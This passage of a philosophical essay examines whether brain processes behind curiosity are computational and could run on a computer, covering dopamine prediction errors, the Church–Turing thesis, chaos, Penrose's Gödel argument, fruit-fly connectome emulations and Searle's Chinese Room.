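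In a 1990 debate with Searle in The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that being easy to describe in computational terms doesn't make something a computer. A computer can simulate digestion or an aeroplane landing, but you can't use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane.

Critics still doubt that Piccinini's mechanistic account correctly separates things that compute from things that don't. When he defended it in a blog post, *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a reader asked whether simple enzymes would also count as computing. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the problem is the idea that the material doesn't matter, because on one reading of that idea too many things compute, and on the other no neuron does.

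### Spikes, digits and moths

The modern case for a computing brain goes back to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. In 1943 they proposed a mathematical neuron that either fires or doesn't. In the form that Bishop describes, each input X is 1 or 0, each has a weight W, and the neuron fires if

X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + b ≥ 0,

where b sets how easily it fires. With two inputs of weight 1 and b = −2, the neuron fires only if both inputs are on, so it works as a logical "and". With b = −1 it fires if either is on, which is "or". A single input with weight −1 and b = 0 gives "not". Networks of these neurons can represent any finite expression in this kind of logic.

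According to *Computation vs Information Processing*, McCulloch and Pitts took their notion of computation from Turing and then greatly influenced computer design. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* adds that the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed their notation in a widely read paper on computer design, and that Turing was using it by 1946. Computer designers partly had brains in mind, so it is unsurprising that computers resemble brains in some respects.

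Real neurons resemble both digital and analogue computers but don't fully match either. They send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a spike mostly either happens or doesn't, like a digital signal. However, a digital computer processes strings of digits in which each digit's place matters, while in many neurons the rate or timing of the spikes seems to carry the information. Rates vary by degrees, as analogue signals do, but a typical analogue signal is continuous, and a neuron's signal consists of separate spikes. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* concludes that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation.

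Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, thinks that the brain is probably analogue, but he uses the word in a slightly different sense. He calls a circuit analogue if it uses one quantity to stand for another, whether or not that quantity varies smoothly. To represent 86, a digital circuit might use the binary digits 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and no volts for each 0, while an analogue circuit might just use 86 volts.

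One proposed test says that a physical system computes if it contains representations and a mechanism that changes them by responding only to the property that represents. Rubbing out the top half of "86" on a blackboard leaves something like "oo", but that isn't arithmetic, because the eraser removes the chalk regardless of which digits it forms.

One of Maley's examples is a moth that bats hunt by sound. The louder the bat's call, the faster certain neurons connected to the moth's ear fire. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it moves erratically or closes its wings. The firing rate represents how close the bat is, and the circuit that controls the wings responds to that rate. Maley counts this as computing, though he stresses that not everything a brain does would qualify.

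Others doubt that firing rates are the whole code. In *The Coding Question*, Gallistel (2017) argues that rates would waste energy and be awkward to calculate with, and that spike trains more plausibly carry numbers in a combinatorial code. If so, brains may be closer to digital computers than the moth example suggests.

This affects the third premise as well as the second, because Turing's result may not cover what neurons do. A digital computer can often approximate analogue processes, but that leaves open whether the approximation is good enough.

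### A learning rule in the midbrain

The strongest evidence that motivation in particular involves computation comes from dopamine neurons. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from monkeys with a rule from reinforcement learning. The monkeys learned that a signal, such as a light, meant that juice was coming. In simplified form, the rule calculates

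error = reward now + reward still expected − reward previously expected.

The result is the reward prediction error. It works like the prediction error in a curiosity program, except that it concerns only reward. Suppose the juice is worth 1:

- Before the monkey has learned anything, juice arrives unexpectedly. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst.
- After learning, the light makes the monkey expect juice. The error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the neurons now fire a burst there. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and they hardly respond.
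- If the light comes on but the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons fire less than usual at about the moment when the juice was due.

The last case is the most impressive, because nothing happens to the monkey at that moment except that its expectation fails.

Later work showed that the signal can affect learning. An animal that already expects food after a sound usually learns little about a light that comes on with the sound, because the light adds no information about the food. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) activated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

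The dopamine signal seems to stand for the result of an equation and change what the rest of the brain does later, so it is a good candidate for computing by either Maley's test or Piccinini's. Searle could object that planets follow equations too, and nobody thinks that Mars calculates its orbit, but no part of Mars has a state that does this. The signal is also relevant to curiosity, since dopamine neurons in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys responded to the prospect of information too.

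Researchers have challenged the match, however. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that dopamine in mice helps them work backwards from a reward to its likely cause. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, reported results that conflicted with that model but fitted the older kind of rule, as long as the rule also represented the time between trials. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed that dopamine sets how fast a mouse learns rather than being the error itself. Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found that dopamine in one part of the striatum tracks how far an action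 departs from what the mouse usually does, regardless of reward.

These challenges mostly replace one computation with another, so they do little to weaken the second premise directly. But they show that a good fit between an equation and neural recordings is weaker evidence than it first appears, because several equations can fit the same recordings. None of this work shows that all of curiosity is computational.

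### Theory or metaphor?

Some neuroscientists think that talk of the brain as a computer was never a theory. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette (2013) considers the phrase "reverse engineering the brain", which treats evolution as an engineer who left no plans. He says that all scientists try to work out mechanisms, but we wouldn't say that astronomers are reverse engineering anything, so the phrase must imply more than a search for mechanisms.

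*Brains as computers* (2022) argues that a computer is a machine that someone can program. Nobody programs a brain, unless we say metaphorically that evolution or learning does. It also argues that the metaphor seems to explain more than it does. Words such as "memory" and "calculation" described minds before they described machines, so we learn little when we apply them to the mind again.

Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, replied that the two sides are using different definitions. In computer science, they say, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, so brains are literally computers. In everyday use, a computer is a manufactured device that works through its inputs in sequence, which a brain obviously is not. They recommend that researchers say which definition they mean and get on with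 their work.

Maley denies that a computer must be able to run arbitrary programs or have software loaded into it. Slide rules meet neither requirement, but people used them to compute for centuries. He thinks investigation can settle whether the brain is a computer, so the question isn't just about words.

That depends on whether brains really contain representations. Some philosophers, including Frances Egan (2010, 2025, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), think that assigning meanings to brain states is only a useful way to predict and explain behaviour. On that view, whether the moth's neurons pass Maley's test would be partly up to us. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a different objection to the comparison in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argued that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, because what neurons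 do is closely tied to the living material they are made of.

### How much of the second premise survives

The table takes each definition in turn and asks whether the processes behind curiosity are computational.

| What computing requires | Does the second premise hold? |
|---|---|
| States that someone can label to match a program | Yes, but a rock computes too |
| Causal structure that matches the program, including paths not taken | Yes, if a description in separate states captures everything that matters |
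| A mechanism whose function is to process signals by rule, whatever they are made of | Probably for some of the processes, but not if their particular chemistry matters |
| A mechanism that works on representations | Probably for some of them, and the computing may be analogue |
| Someone who can program the machine | No, except as a metaphor |
| The ability to compute any computable function | It doesn't follow |

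The last answer may seem odd, since Richards and Lillicrap count the whole brain as a computer, but the brain could be a universal computer even if curiosity weren't among the things it computes. In the same way, a person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, and this wouldn't show that the person's wish to stop was one of those programs.

The third and fourth definitions are the most useful for the argument from the brain, because they exclude rocks but leave open whether the brain is a computer. By these definitions, there is decent evidence that some of the processes behind wanting a reward are computational, and rather less evidence about those behind wanting to know. But the argument works only if every process that curiosity depends on is computational. If hormones or the chemistry of brain cells contribute something that no signal carries, a program could reproduce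 all the brain's computing and still leave it out.

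## Could a computer reproduce everything a brain does?

The third premise is that the processes behind curiosity can run on another computer. This is easy to accept if all of them are computations in Turing's sense. If some are analogue or depend on chemistry, the premise is partly a claim about physics, namely that a digital computer can reproduce whatever in a brain makes a person curious.

Church's thesis doesn't imply that a computer can simulate a brain, because the thesis isn't about brains. Many people think that mathematicians settled the question in the 1930s. Even Searle, a critic of the computational view, says it follows trivially from the thesis that a computer can simulate a brain.

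### What a clerk can work out

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a clerk could do by rote with pencil and paper, given unlimited time. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the thesis is about what such a person can do.

Turing argued that a machine can do any calculation a clerk can do by following rules. A clerk can tell apart only so many symbols, see only so many squares of paper at once, and be in only so many "states of mind", so a machine with a tape and a table of rules can copy each step. Hardly anyone doubts this thesis, partly because several mathematicians defined rule-following in quite different ways and their definitions cover exactly the same functions.

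In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Jack Copeland warns against confusing that thesis with what he calls the simulation thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any process with a mathematical description. He finds this mistake in the work of Searle, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and several others. Neither Church nor Turing proved the simulation thesis, and in its most general form it is false.

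Copeland's counterexample uses a function h. For any number n, h(n) is 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. No Turing machine can work out h for every n, but a machine could if it took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would write 0, then imitate the nth Turing machine, and change the 0 to 1 if that machine stopped. After two moments it would have done infinitely many steps, and the right answer would be on its tape. Nobody knows how to build this machine, and it may be physically impossible, but we can describe it precisely. Copeland thinks it is an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

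### From clerks to physics

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He suggested that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the system. If the system behaves randomly, the simulation has to match its probabilities but needn't produce the same result each time.

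An ordinary Turing machine fails this test under classical physics. A pendulum can start from any angle in a continuous range, but a Turing machine accepts only finite strings of symbols, and there are fewer strings than angles. So the machine can only approximate the swing in small steps. Deutsch argued that a quantum computer could meet his standard, as far as anyone knew, although it would compute only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can.

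He regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. It would be in doubt if someone had good physical grounds to think that a device computes something like h, which might happen one day. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends a more modest version, limited to functions that a physical system can be used to compute, and finds that the proposed counterexamples do not come close to refuting it.

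The argument from the brain needs much less than Deutsch's principle:

| Claim | Status | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program | Proved | Yes, and it is enough if curiosity is a computation in Turing's sense |
| A Turing machine can do whatever a clerk can do by rote | Almost universally accepted | No |
| A computer can closely approximate whatever in a brain matters to curiosity | Open, but plausible | Yes, if some of the processes are analogue or chemical |
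| A computer can perfectly simulate every physical system | Open | No |

The third row is a claim about brains, so it needs evidence about brains. Piccinini (2007) makes a similar point about the whole computational theory of mind in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*. He thinks the Church–Turing thesis does nothing to support that theory.

### A chaotic rule

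Approximating a brain might seem hopeless if brains are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The Slashdot reader whose comment inspired the argument thought brains couldn't be chaotic, because a chaotic brain would not work. That is reasonable if "chaotic" has its everyday meaning, but a mathematically chaotic system can follow an exact rule.

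Take the rule

x′ = 4x(1 − x),

where x is a number between 0 and 1 and x′ is the next one. Starting from 0.3, the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The table compares this run with one that starts a millionth higher.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 | 0.00002 |
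| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 | 0.91 |

The gap roughly doubles at each step, so a measurement accurate to one part in a million allows useful predictions for about 20 steps. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only ten more. If the first column were a real system and the second a computer's simulation of it, the simulation would be useless as a forecast by step 20.

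It would still get the general pattern right. For almost any starting value, x spends a third of its time below ¼ in the long run, a third between ¼ and ¾, and a third above ¾. (Exceptions include 0.75, which never changes.) Similarly, climate scientists can estimate how wet Januaries will be without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day.

An error in the rule, however, can destroy the pattern. If we replace the 4 with 3.2, nearly every run settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. So a simulation can tolerate small errors in the starting state much better than errors in the rule, and the same is probably true of simulated brains.

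### One extra spike

Real neurons are noisy. The channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random, and a spike that reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, often fails to release any chemical signal.

Brains also seem to amplify small disturbances. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated from recordings in the cortex of living rats that a single extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the exact timing of most spikes is too noisy to carry much information, and that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky had shown in 1996 that model networks become chaotic when strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel, as they seem to do in the cortex.

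On the other hand, a neuron can be very reliable. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave a neuron from a rat's cortex the same fluctuating current, and it fired at nearly the same moments each time, often to within a millisecond. With a steady current, the timing varied from one trial to the next. How noisy a neuron is therefore depends partly on its input.

So brains are probably chaotic in the mathematical sense at least some of the time, and they work anyway. This corrects the Slashdot reader but barely weakens his or her conclusion. Suppose one extra spike would have made a child reach for the red box instead of the blue one. The child would still be curious. Functional curiosity is a pattern of exploring and losing interest. A simulation has to reproduce that pattern, including how it would change if the boxes were different, but it needn't predict which box the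 child opens on a particular occasion.

Another reader who replied to destinyland suggested that an AI would need some randomness to be curious, such as looking up random words in a dictionary. This would give the AI variety, but it would be no more interested in a new word than in one it had looked up a hundred times.

### Gödel and the mathematicians

The best-known argument that no computer could match a person comes from logic. The British philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about consistent systems of arithmetic, meaning those that never prove both a sentence and its denial. In outline:

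1. Suppose that some program, F, produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician could ever prove.
2. Gödel's method gives us a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F never produces G.
3. If F did produce G, it could also retrace its steps and prove that it had produced G, which would amount to proving that G is false. It would then have contradicted itself. So if F is consistent, it never produces G, and G is true.
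4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F can't produce, which contradicts step 1. Since F could have been any program, no program matches the mathematician.

Most logicians reject the argument at step 4. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that step 3 establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and that F can prove this too. To outdo F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, but by step 1 F completely describes what he or she can prove.

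One reason to doubt that anyone knows this is that people may be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Turing made a related point in 1947, when he said that Gödel's theorem puts no limit on a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

Even if people are consistent, they may be unable to prove it. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if a mathematician is such a system, they could at most trust that they are consistent. F would also be so complicated that a mathematician who was shown its code might have no idea whether it was consistent, or that it described anyone in particular.

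In his later version, Penrose tries to avoid this by having mathematicians suppose that they are F and reason from their confidence that their own methods are sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from that confidence, because a reasoner who is certain of being sound will fall into contradiction whether or not a computer could simulate it.

Penrose's argument also requires a non-computable physical process in the brain, because a brain that followed only computable laws couldn't do what he thinks mathematicians do. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process is a quantum effect in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such effects would die out in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to influence a neuron, though Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions. One reader who replied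 to destinyland liked Penrose's idea but admitted there was no evidence for it.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that no program could match a mathematician's grasp of arithmetic. A baby staring at a box or a mouse investigating another mouse isn't proving theorems, so we would need a further argument to show that their curiosity depends on anything a computer can't reproduce.

### A universe in a program

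At the other extreme, Schmidhuber suggests that a deterministic program could compute the whole universe. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had suggested in the 1960s that the universe is a kind of computer. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) name the general idea after him in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*.

Some of the Slashdot readers objected that a computer inside the universe would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. Another answered with a link to a PDF file that describes itself. This answer is better than it sounds, because logicians have known since the 1930s that a program can contain a complete description of itself. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses a theorem of this kind to study simulated universes, but this requires assuming the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis.

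Another reader objected that physicists have proved that no hidden information could predict quantum events. This overstates the result. Experiments based on John Bell's work rule out the most natural kind of hidden information, in which nothing influences a distant event faster than light. A program that computed the whole universe at once wouldn't be bound by that limit, but there is no evidence that such a program exists.

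In 2025 Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues argued that a computer couldn't reproduce everything a brain does. They treated a final theory of physics as a formal system like those Gödel studied, which would mean that some truths about the universe couldn't be derived from it. They concluded that the universe involves something beyond any algorithm and that no computer could simulate it.

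The obvious criticism is that a computer can run a system without being able to prove everything about it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. Any laptop can run it, but no program can work out, for every starting pattern, whether the cells will eventually all die. A universe could likewise run on a computer even if no computer could answer every question about it.

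In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to an argument based on the difficulty of simulating certain subatomic particles on a grid. He objects to calling physics "noncomputable" just because the first method someone tried for simulating it didn't work. He separates whether today's methods can simulate known physics from whether any method could. We should make the same distinction when asking whether a computer could simulate a brain.

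### Worms and flies

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce what it does. Current attempts to build one start from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to build a digital worm since 2011, but nobody has reproduced everything the real one does. One reason is that neurons also influence each other outside synapses, through chemicals that spread between cells. A wiring map leaves out these signals and poorly predicts how activity spreads through a living worm.

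The most impressive results come from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons with about 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and if it reaches −45 the neuron fires and resets. The neurons all work identically, apart from their wiring and whether they excite or inhibit others. The team adjusted only one number, the strength given to each connection.

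In every run, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated a neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. Randomly shuffling the strengths of the connections reduced this to 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

They then tested the model on living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 did. That made 101 of the 106 predictions correct, though guessing "no" every time would have got 92 right. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons discourages feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

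The model did badly with one type of neuron that apparently relies on neuropeptides, chemicals that adjust how other neurons behave. It also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, which leaves nothing to inhibit. The model also leaves out hunger and other internal states. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) explains that a connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. In terms of the chaotic rule, researchers know the form of the equation but aren't sure whether the number in it is 4 or 3.2.

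One way to fill in the missing numbers is to train the model. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, also from 2024, used the measured wiring of part of a fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. The model neurons then behaved much like the real ones, including two types that respond to movement in particular directions.

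### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder's claim that this was the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours.

The company's own description is more cautious. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, and that the two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A few of the brain model's output neurons set the fly's turning and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated eyes work but have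 little influence on what the fly does.

This arrangement makes it hard to tell how much the brain contributes. Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the point by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and training the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports their result, along with a comment from neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepts that the simulation isn't a full copy of a fly. His 2024 study compared the real wiring with shuffled wiring, and the embodied fly needs a similar comparison.

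A larger map, MaleCNS, followed in September 2026. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). It includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which earlier maps of the brain lacked, so a model could in principle control the body with fewer shortcuts. Within days people had posted videos of virtual flies in Minecraft and Doom. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check had no complete loop from the senses to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

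Work on mice is less advanced, though larger in scale. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. Later that year a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the wiring of an entire mouse cortex, so the team had to construct much of it from statistics about typical mice, and the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. Eon hopes to emulate a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

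### Exploring without instructions

None of these emulations has explored unless researchers built that behavior in. Shiu's model does nothing until researchers activate some of its neurons. Eon Systems describes foraging as a task in which the fly has to "wander until it detects the food cue", and says its emulation largely lacks learning. A fly that can't learn can't lose interest in what it has learned, so its wandering can't be functional curiosity. The simulated flies that Kutscher and colleagues trained did explore, but only because the researchers had given them an intrinsic reward.

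So far, brain emulation supports the third premise for simple feeding and grooming, but has hardly tested it for curiosity. Research on people and animals links curiosity to dopamine, learning and changing internal states, and the fly models leave out nearly all of these. This gap in the models is no reason to think that a computer couldn't include them.

A proper test would need an emulation that can learn. Researchers could put a familiar object and a new one in front of an emulated monkey, with no reward for novelty in the program, and see whether it investigates the new object and then loses interest. They could also switch off its zona incerta, the region that real monkeys need to seek out new things normally. If the emulated monkey then sought out new things less, that would be good evidence that the program had copied the monkey's curiosity along with the rest of its brain.

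## Does Searle's Chinese Room show that a program cannot be curious?

Suppose researchers built that emulated monkey, and it investigated new objects, lost interest in them, and explored less when its zona incerta was switched off. Searle could accept these results. He thought a computer could simulate whatever a brain does, but he used the Chinese Room to argue that running the right program would not by itself give the simulation a mind.

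### A man with a rule book

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs gave the same sort of answer because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Some people thought this meant that the programs literally understood the stories.

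Searle tested the idea by imagining that he did the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and specify which shapes to send back in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

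The same people also send Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers normally. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either. He says its understanding is zero, unlike his partial understanding of German.

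Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote a chess program as a series of instructions that a person could follow without knowing how to play. This raises the question of who, if anyone, was playing chess. Much of the debate about Searle's room is over the same question.

### Symbols and what they mean

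Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, reduced the argument to three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.

Conclusion: running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Syntax is the form of symbols, and semantics is their meaning. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" is responding to the syntax. A person who works out the answer also knows that "4" means four. Thoughts and many other mental states have intentionality, which means that they are about something. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Curiosity is always about something, unlike some anxiety. A child who is curious may wonder what is in a box. So if Searle is right about understanding, his argument should also apply to curiosity.

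The thought experiment is meant to support the third axiom. Searle adds that if he got bored in the room, he could decide to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window took them for stock market predictions. The shapes of the symbols would not make either interpretation wrong.

Searle disputes the fourth premise of the argument from the brain, that whatever runs the right processes is curious. He does not dispute the first premise. He grants that people are machines, and that an artificial machine with a brain's relevant powers could think, perhaps with a different chemistry.

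Searle even accuses his opponents of a kind of dualism. If the mind is a program that can run on anything, he says, then it has no special connection with the brain. This is a little unfair, since functionalists think that something physical has to run the program.

Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often assume. He defines strong AI as the claim that anything running the right program *must* have a mind. One counterexample would refute that claim, but it wouldn't show that no programmed machine has a mind. So even if the Chinese Room argument succeeds, a computer could still be curious, though its program alone wouldn't make it curious.

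### A thirsty computer and a bored clerk

In a 1982 review of *The Mind's I*, edited by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Searle applied the argument to a motive, thirst. He imagined a computer made of beer cans running a program that simulates thirst. He thought it absurd to call the cans thirsty, and said he could go through the program's steps himself without wanting a drink. In an exchange with Dennett in *The New York Review of Books* two months later, he stressed that his opponents have to say that cans with the right program, inputs and outputs must be thirsty, not just that they might be, and that such cans could equally worry about their tax deductions.

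Thirst is an easy case for Searle because it normally comes from a body's need for water, and the beer cans have no such need. Curiosity is less tied to the body, and a computer can at least take in information, which is what a curious creature is looking for. The matching case for curiosity therefore has to include information that the system can get.

Imagine a clerk in a windowless office. Slips of paper with numbers on them come through a slot, and a rule book tells him what calculations to do. Without knowing it, he is predicting what a robot's camera will show on each of three channels and calculating how wrong the predictions were. When the error for channel 3 falls from 0.50 to 0.35, he writes 0.15 in a ledger. No other channel has a higher figure in the ledger, so he pushes a card with a 3 on it through the slot. In another building, the robot turns to a screen showing a puzzle.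 Later, when the ledger figures for channel 3 drop to zero, he sends out a different card and the robot turns away.

The clerk doesn't know that there is a robot or a puzzle. He may well be curious about what the slips are for, but that curiosity has no effect on where the robot looks.

The robot shows curious behaviour, whatever the clerk feels. The whole system also seems to have functional curiosity, because the figure in the ledger makes the robot seek information that no outside task requires, and the figure shrinks as the system learns. The clerk's indifference doesn't count against this, because the definition doesn't require each part of a curious system to be interested, just as a neuron in a curious child presumably isn't interested in anything.

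So the clerk example counts against programmed functional curiosity only if the figures in his ledger have to mean something to someone. It counts more directly against programmed felt curiosity, because the clerk has computed everything the program computes and has felt no wish to know about the puzzle. But we can draw a conclusion about the program from this only if the clerk is the one who should have felt that wish.

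### Who is supposed to understand?

The most common response to Searle, called the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the paper he works on.

Searle answers by imagining that he memorizes everything, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors, so that the system contains nothing that isn't in him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the system doesn't either. He is somewhat embarrassed to have to say this, because he finds it so implausible that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could combine with "bits of paper" to form something that does.

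Dennett objected in his 1982 letter that the phrase makes the system sound trivial, when a program that could hold any conversation would be enormous. He suggested picturing a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He also defended his claim that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle had compared this to insisting that a person digests pizza but their stomach doesn't. Dennett replied by asking which part of Searle *enjoys* the pizza. He argued that it would be silly to look for such a part, and just as silly to deny that a whole system understands because its parts don't.

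Searle replied that he never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack. Water is liquid though no molecule of it is, and he thinks consciousness is a feature of the brain in much the same way. He objects that neither the man nor the system can attach meaning to the symbols, which brings the dispute back to his third axiom.

The argument from the memorized rule book has a weakness, because something inside a man can have a property that he lacks. A man who weighs 70 kilograms, for example, has a brain that weighs about 1.4. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a better example, which is that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve them if we tried. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorized the rules to a case of multiple personality, with one person in his head who speaks only English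 and another who speaks only Chinese.

Cole supports this by considering questions someone outside might ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be true of Searle, and his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. With a longer rule book, Searle could also produce answers in Korean that express quite different memories and opinions. Cole thinks that if following the rules creates any understanding, it belongs to minds other than Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

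The clerk, too, could memorize his rules and go round the three screens himself, watching whichever one his sums pick out. There would then be two explanations for his spending ten minutes on the puzzle. One is that he needs the money, and would go home if his employer stopped paying him. The other is that his sums show more progress there than anywhere else. The first gives his own motive, so he is not functionally curious about the puzzle. Searle would say the second gives nobody's motive. Cole could say it gives someone else's, if there is anyone else. The thought experiment can't settle which of them is right, because the clerk would report the same boredom either way.

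Searle also objects that the systems reply would make minds too common. His stomach takes things in, changes them and passes them on, and someone could describe this as running a program. If that were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. Functional curiosity wouldn't be as common. A stomach, for example, has no state that makes it look for information and that fades once it has learned something.

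### A camera on the roof

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and they propose putting it in a robot body. With cameras, arms and legs, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, as children do when they learn the word "hamburger".

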